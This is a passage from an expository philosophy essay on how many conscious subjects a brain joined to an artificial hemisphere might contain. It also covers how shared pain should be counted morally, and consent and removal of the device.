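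The fourth row could imply far more than three subjects. If the whole hybrid and both its halves are conscious, the hybrid minus one electrode seems as good a candidate for consciousness as the whole. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, makes this point about global workspace theory. A workspace that lost any one neuron would still be a workspace, so the theory seems to imply many overlapping subjects in every head, unless it adds a rule that only the largest one counts. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* treats this result as absurd, and so as a reason to doubt that consciousness is physical.

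### One connection at a time

Schwitzgebel and Nelson have an argument for the last row of the table. They developed it for Aleph, the computer with 200 robots, but it applies just as well to two hemispheres.

1. With no connection between them, the living and electronic hemispheres are two subjects.
2. With enough connections of the right kind, they are one.
3. Engineers could get from the first state to the second by adding one tiny connection at a time.
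4. It would be surprising if a single one of these additions turned two subjects into one.
5. So for some stretch in the middle, the number of subjects is indeterminate.

The argument assumes that how parts exchange information determines whether they form one mind or many. It also assumes that vague terms can have real borderline cases. Some philosophers of language think every vague term has an exact boundary that nobody can discover, so they could reject the last step.

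One reply is that the change might be sudden. Water cools gradually and then freezes, and a beam bends gradually under added weight until it snaps. Two hemispheres might likewise run almost independently until one more connection made them work together in a new way. Small hybrids such as Le Masson's thalamic circuit do show sudden changes, but the rhythm that appeared in that circuit blocked information, so it hardly looks like two minds becoming one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think it unlikely that every possible way of joining two systems has a sudden change exactly where the number of minds changes. They add in the 2025 paper that even freezing has intermediate stages when examined closely.

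The other reply is that facts about experience are sharp even if facts about functioning are not. Either there is something it is like to see the whole beach or there isn't, and it is hard to understand what a borderline case would be. On this view, two hybrids could differ by one wire, behave identically and give the same reports, though one contained a single stream of experience and the other contained two. Integrated information theory has this consequence because of its exclusion postulate, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson count that against the theory.

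They also give a harder case for anyone who believes there is a sharp fact about how many minds exist. Imagine 200 robots that do nearly all their thinking in one shared box. Each has 999,999 experiences that arise in the box and one that arises in its own body, such as a faint circle or square at the edge of its vision. Now suppose someone switches off the private experiences. If one mind remains, removing a barely noticeable shape from each robot's view has eliminated 199 minds. If 200 remain, they all have exactly the same experiences, produced by the same processors, so nothing in those experiences makes them 200 minds rather than one.

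Someone who believes in sharp facts can accept one of these results, since they already think that experience doesn't follow functioning closely. Indeterminacy is uncomfortable too, because it implies that when the woman says she can see the whole beach, there may be no fact about whether anyone sees all of it. The case for indeterminacy is strongest for people who already expect consciousness to depend on a gradual feature of the brain, including most supporters of global workspace theory.

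### A fraction of an experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that an amount of experience can be fractional, which differs from being indeterminate because a fraction has an exact value. He starts with two brains in exactly the same conscious state and asks whether there are two experiences or one experience with two physical bases.

Bostrom thinks that two exact copies of a brain have two separate experiences. If they shared one experience, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, and there would be no moral objection to doing it. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already. In that case, if exact copies shared a single experience, nobody could cause any pain, because every possible pain would already exist whatever anyone did.

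He then asks when one experience becomes two. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines splitting such a computer lengthways, wire by wire.

1. A current flows along a copper wire.
2. Someone imagines a plane that divides the wire into an upper and a lower half.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into that plane.
4. The two halves move apart.

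Once every component has gone through these steps, there are two computers and two experiences. Imagining a plane can't have created the second experience, and neither can moving apart two halves that already worked separately, so the doubling happens at the third step. Before that step, current blocked in the upper half would have flowed through the lower half instead, but afterwards each half could respond independently if its input changed.

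The insulation might also leak, so that each signal has some chance of crossing. Or the computer might have unreliable parts that happen to give all the right outputs. Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary to pick an exact degree of reliability at which the whole experience appears. He suggests there could be, say, 0.85 of a stream of experience. The stream would feel no different from a complete one, but there would be less of it. He suggests the same could happen to Joe as chips replaced his neurons. He allows that one could instead call such cases indeterminate and use the fraction to describe them more precisely.

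This matters most for a hybrid with a backup. Suppose engineers gave someone an electronic copy of their living hemisphere that received the same inputs and went through the same steps. If signals crossed between the two at every step, so that neither could diverge from the other, there would be one experience with a spare physical basis. If the copy ran by itself, and electronics can support experience, there would be two experiences. If the links were unreliable, the amount of experience might lie between one and two. The woman on the beach is a different case because her hemispheres divide the work instead of duplicating it, so calling her 1.5 subjects would need some other justification.

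### Two minds, one person

Even if the woman has two minds, she may still be one person. Schechter (2018) argues in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* that this is true of split-brain patients. On her account, the thinkers in the two hemispheres, L and R, both have conscious thoughts, including thoughts about themselves. But L, who does nearly all the talking, says "I" about anything either of them has done. L may ask "Why did I do that?" about something R did, but never says "She did it."

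Schechter traces this to the body. People usually tell themselves apart from others without thinking about it, because each person feels one body from the inside and moves it directly, and other people have different bodies. L and R feel and move the same body, so neither can pick itself out this way. They might manage it by reasoning, but she thinks a person needs the immediate ability, since relations between people depend on it. For example, someone can be embarrassed in front of another person only if they take that person to be someone else, and R can't be embarrassed in front of L. Because L and R can't relate to each other as two people, they make up one person.

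A sceptic will say that L fails to recognise R because there is no R. Schechter considers this possibility and answers that a second thinker would be hard to notice. L would find only that the body sometimes did things L hadn't intended, and people struggling with an addiction constantly have that experience without suspecting that somebody else is involved. Years of seizures before the operation would also have accustomed a patient to losing control. This explains how R could go unnoticed, but the evidence that R exists has to come from the laboratory tests, which researchers still dispute.

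On Schechter's view, the woman on the beach is one person, whether she has one mind or two, because both hemispheres feel and move her body. Engineers could change that, without altering the link between the hemispheres, by giving the artificial one a camera and a robot arm that it alone could use. It might then learn to distinguish itself from its living partner, as the Hogan twins distinguish themselves from each other, and there would be a case for counting two people. Schechter is counting persons, who can make promises and hold each other responsible, which makes it less odd that having a separate body should matter, even if the difference is only an extra arm and a camera.

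### Does a shared pain count twice?

The number of subjects matters morally because pain and pleasure are usually bad or good for someone. Suppose the woman burns her hand on a stove. If both hemispheres are subjects and each has its own pain, there are two pains. But if the two subjects overlap, a single pain might belong to both. The philosophers Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo asked in 2024 whether that would be as bad as one pain or as bad as two.

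Call the value of the shared experience S, and the value of everything else that each subject feels about the burn U₁ and U₂. The two ways of counting are

counting states: S + U₁ + U₂

counting subjects: 2S + U₁ + U₂

so they always differ by S. In the next table, which uses invented values, the burn is worth −10 to each subject in every row, and only the division between shared and unshared changes.

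| Shared experience | Unshared distress of each subject | Counting states | Counting subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| −2 | −8 | −18 | −20 |
| −9 | −1 | −11 | −20 |

The choice could affect who gets help. Suppose a doctor has enough painkiller for either the overlapping pair or two unconnected people whose burns are worth −7 each, a total of −14. Someone who counts subjects will treat the pair first in every row. Someone who counts states will treat the pair first in the top two rows but not in the last, even though each member of the pair is suffering more than either of the other two people.

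That result seems unfair. Roelofs and Sebo describe two friends who share the sensations of one hand and nothing else. If someone hits the hand with a hammer, both friends are in severe pain, and most people would want to count each friend's pain.

Other cases suggest counting states rather than subjects. If every person contains many overlapping subjects, a large person contains more of them than a small one, so counting subjects would make a blow to the large person's hand far worse. Mørch reports that Jonathan Simon argues against overlap itself on the similar ground that it would give people with more neurons higher moral status. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* asks whether, if China as a whole had a mind, China minus one person would have another that deserved its own moral weight. The same question arises for a hybrid minus any one of its electrodes. Counting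 states avoids this problem because a pain shared by a thousand subjects counts only once.

### Where the badness lies

Roelofs and Sebo count states, but they think they can still explain why both friends matter. They appeal to a form of holism, the view that how good or bad an experience is depends largely on the rest of the mind it belongs to. On this view, if the Hogan twins shared a single taste of ketchup, the taste was neither good nor bad in itself. The value lay in their separate reactions, Krista's enjoyment and Tatiana's dislike. Similarly, people enjoy frightening films and hard climbs even though these involve feelings they would normally avoid.

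Roelofs and Sebo say the same may be true of the friends' pain. On a strong version of holism, the shared sensation has no value of its own, and all the badness is in each friend's separate suffering. Both methods then give −20, as in the first row of the table. On a weaker version, the sensation is somewhat bad in itself, but the fear, the frustration and the bad memories are worse. The methods then nearly agree, as in the second row. When two subjects share almost everything, as the overlapping subjects in a crowd do, little unshared badness remains, and counting states gives roughly the value of one pain.

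This only works if the unpleasantness of pain depends on a person's wider attitudes and emotions. Roelofs and Sebo accept that neuroscience could show otherwise. If a dedicated mechanism produced the unpleasantness and two subjects shared that mechanism, they would be in the third row, however much their minds otherwise differed. A hybrid might well be built this way, with an artificial hemisphere connected to the deep structures that seem to spread emotional arousal in split-brain patients. The two subjects might then share distress but not sights or thoughts, and holism would do least to reconcile the two ways of counting.

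Holism can also be too strong for Roelofs and Sebo's purposes. Mørch describes an argument by the philosopher Pierfrancesco Basile that what an experience is like depends on everything else the person is experiencing, so that coffee doesn't taste quite the same in Naples as in Edinburgh. If so, a pain felt while seeing the sea would differ from one felt while seeing the cliffs, and the two subjects couldn't share a pain. There would be two pains and no puzzle about how to count them. Mørch finds the argument powerful but doubts that experience is that holistic. Roelofs and Sebo need only the value of an experience to depend on its surroundings, so the sensation itself could still be the same for both subjects.

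Javier-Castellanos (2023), in *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?*, objects to counting experiential states instead of the people who have them. In his example, Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines, but Manuel will later split into two people. On one theory of identity, those two people already share his body. It would be strange to give him the only painkiller for that reason. A natural response is to count states, since the two people share a single pain and treating it relieves no more pain than treating Jimena's.

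Javier-Castellanos thinks this response fails. He argues that pains are bad because they are bad for those who feel them, so someone who counts pains and ignores the number of sufferers wrongly treats pain as if it mattered apart from those who feel it. He would rather give up the theory that implies there are two people in Manuel's body.

Roelofs and Sebo reply that holism already takes account of the sufferers. When two minds overlap only slightly, most of the badness of a shared pain comes from its effects on each mind as a whole, and they count those effects separately. The reply is convincing for the first two rows of the table but not for the third, where two subjects are each at −10 and the total is only −11. To defend that total, one has to say that the second sufferer adds almost nothing, which Javier-Castellanos denies.

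### Can the whole be content while a part suffers?

If the woman is a whole with conscious parts, she might be happy while one of them isn't. Roelofs and Sebo think this depends on the size of the part. It would be hard for a mind to be pleased if both its halves were displeased, but easy if the unhappy parts were tiny and numerous. An artificial hemisphere is half of the hybrid, so its misery would probably affect how the woman felt overall. A small chip with a trace of experience could be miserable without affecting her, so her saying she felt fine would be no evidence about the chip.

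This doesn't mean that anyone should worry about every chip. Rethink Priorities' *Do brains contain many conscious subsystems* considers whether ordinary brains contain subjects other than the one who speaks. It concludes that many groups of neurons are highly unlikely to be related in the right way to be conscious, even if they do something as complex as a whole brain does, and it recommends against acting on the idea for now. The same recommendation seems right for a retinal chip or a seizure detector. An artificial hemisphere designed to perceive and decide like a living one would deserve more thought, at least from anyone who thinks electronics can support experience.

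### Who has to agree?

Zohny and Savulescu discuss consent for two people who link their brains. They argue that medical ethics needs no radical change as long as doctors can identify whose interests are at stake. If the two minds have merged completely, with one set of beliefs and desires, doctors can treat them as one patient. If they still want different things, for example if one wants an antidepressant and the other refuses it, doctors have to balance the interests of two patients.

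Zohny and Savulescu's approach extends fairly easily to a hybrid with one subject. The woman consents to changes in her device as she would to any other treatment. If there are two subjects, she may be signing for only one of them, probably the one that controls speech. Doctors could give the artificial hemisphere its own way to answer and see whether the answers differed. But matching answers would be weak evidence that both consented, since one hemisphere might be repeating what it received from the other. A subject in the device couldn't have agreed to the original operation, because that subject didn't exist until the engineers switched the device on.

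Schechter's view would separate consent from welfare. If the woman is one person with two minds, doctors need only her permission for the treatment. But both minds might suffer from it, so doctors would still have to consider what it was like for each.

She could try to avoid some of this by leaving instructions before the operation, such as to remove the device if it changed her values. Zohny and Savulescu doubt that this would work in the hardest cases. They imagine a woman with Parkinson's disease who asks in advance that any treatment preserve her personality. Brain stimulation relieves her symptoms but makes her more impulsive and changes her interests. When doctors offer to reverse the change, she refuses because she likes her new life. In a hybrid, it would also be unclear whether the subject who refused was the same one who had written the instructions.

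### Switching off the artificial half

Zohny and Savulescu think separating two linked people may be justified if one of them wants it, because nobody should have to share their experiences with another person. Linked people can each keep their own brain after separation. But if surgeons disconnected the woman's artificial hemisphere, she would lose half her view, and the device would be switched off or left running without a body.

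If her living brain is the only subject and the device has no experience, removing the device takes away an ability, which can still be a serious loss, as patients who had to give up their implants have said. If she and the device form a single subject, removal also takes away part of what produces her experience, as losing a living hemisphere does, but she survives it, and the decision is hers in either case.

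If the device is a second subject, removing it permanently would end that subject's existence. The closest medical comparison is an operation to separate conjoined twins that only one can survive. The living subject's wish to be alone would matter a great deal, but it wouldn't obviously outweigh the other's interest in continuing to exist. A temporary shutdown would be much less serious. If engineers saved the device's state and later restarted it, the interruption might be no worse than a general anaesthetic.

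In practice, doctors would be uncertain about which of these descriptions was true. Suppose removal is worth 10 to the living patient, and would cost a second subject 50 if there were one. If the probability of a second subject is p, the expected value of removal is

10 − 50p

which is positive only if p is below 0.2. These values are invented, and not everyone accepts that a benefit to one subject can make up for the death of another. Someone who rejects that trade might refuse to remove the device even if p were much lower.

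Indeterminacy is a different problem from uncertainty. A doctor who is uncertain whether there is a second subject can hope for better evidence. But if Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right about borderline cases, there may be no answer to whether switching off the device ended somebody's existence, however much evidence the doctor has. The doctor could still give the possible subject a partial weight, such as 0.2, but that would be a moral judgement about how much a borderline subject matters, which no experiment could correct.

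Reducing the possible harm would often be easier than estimating p. If engineers could save the device's state and run it again in another body, a second subject might lose 5 instead of 50. The expected value of removal would then be 10 − 5p, which is positive for any p.
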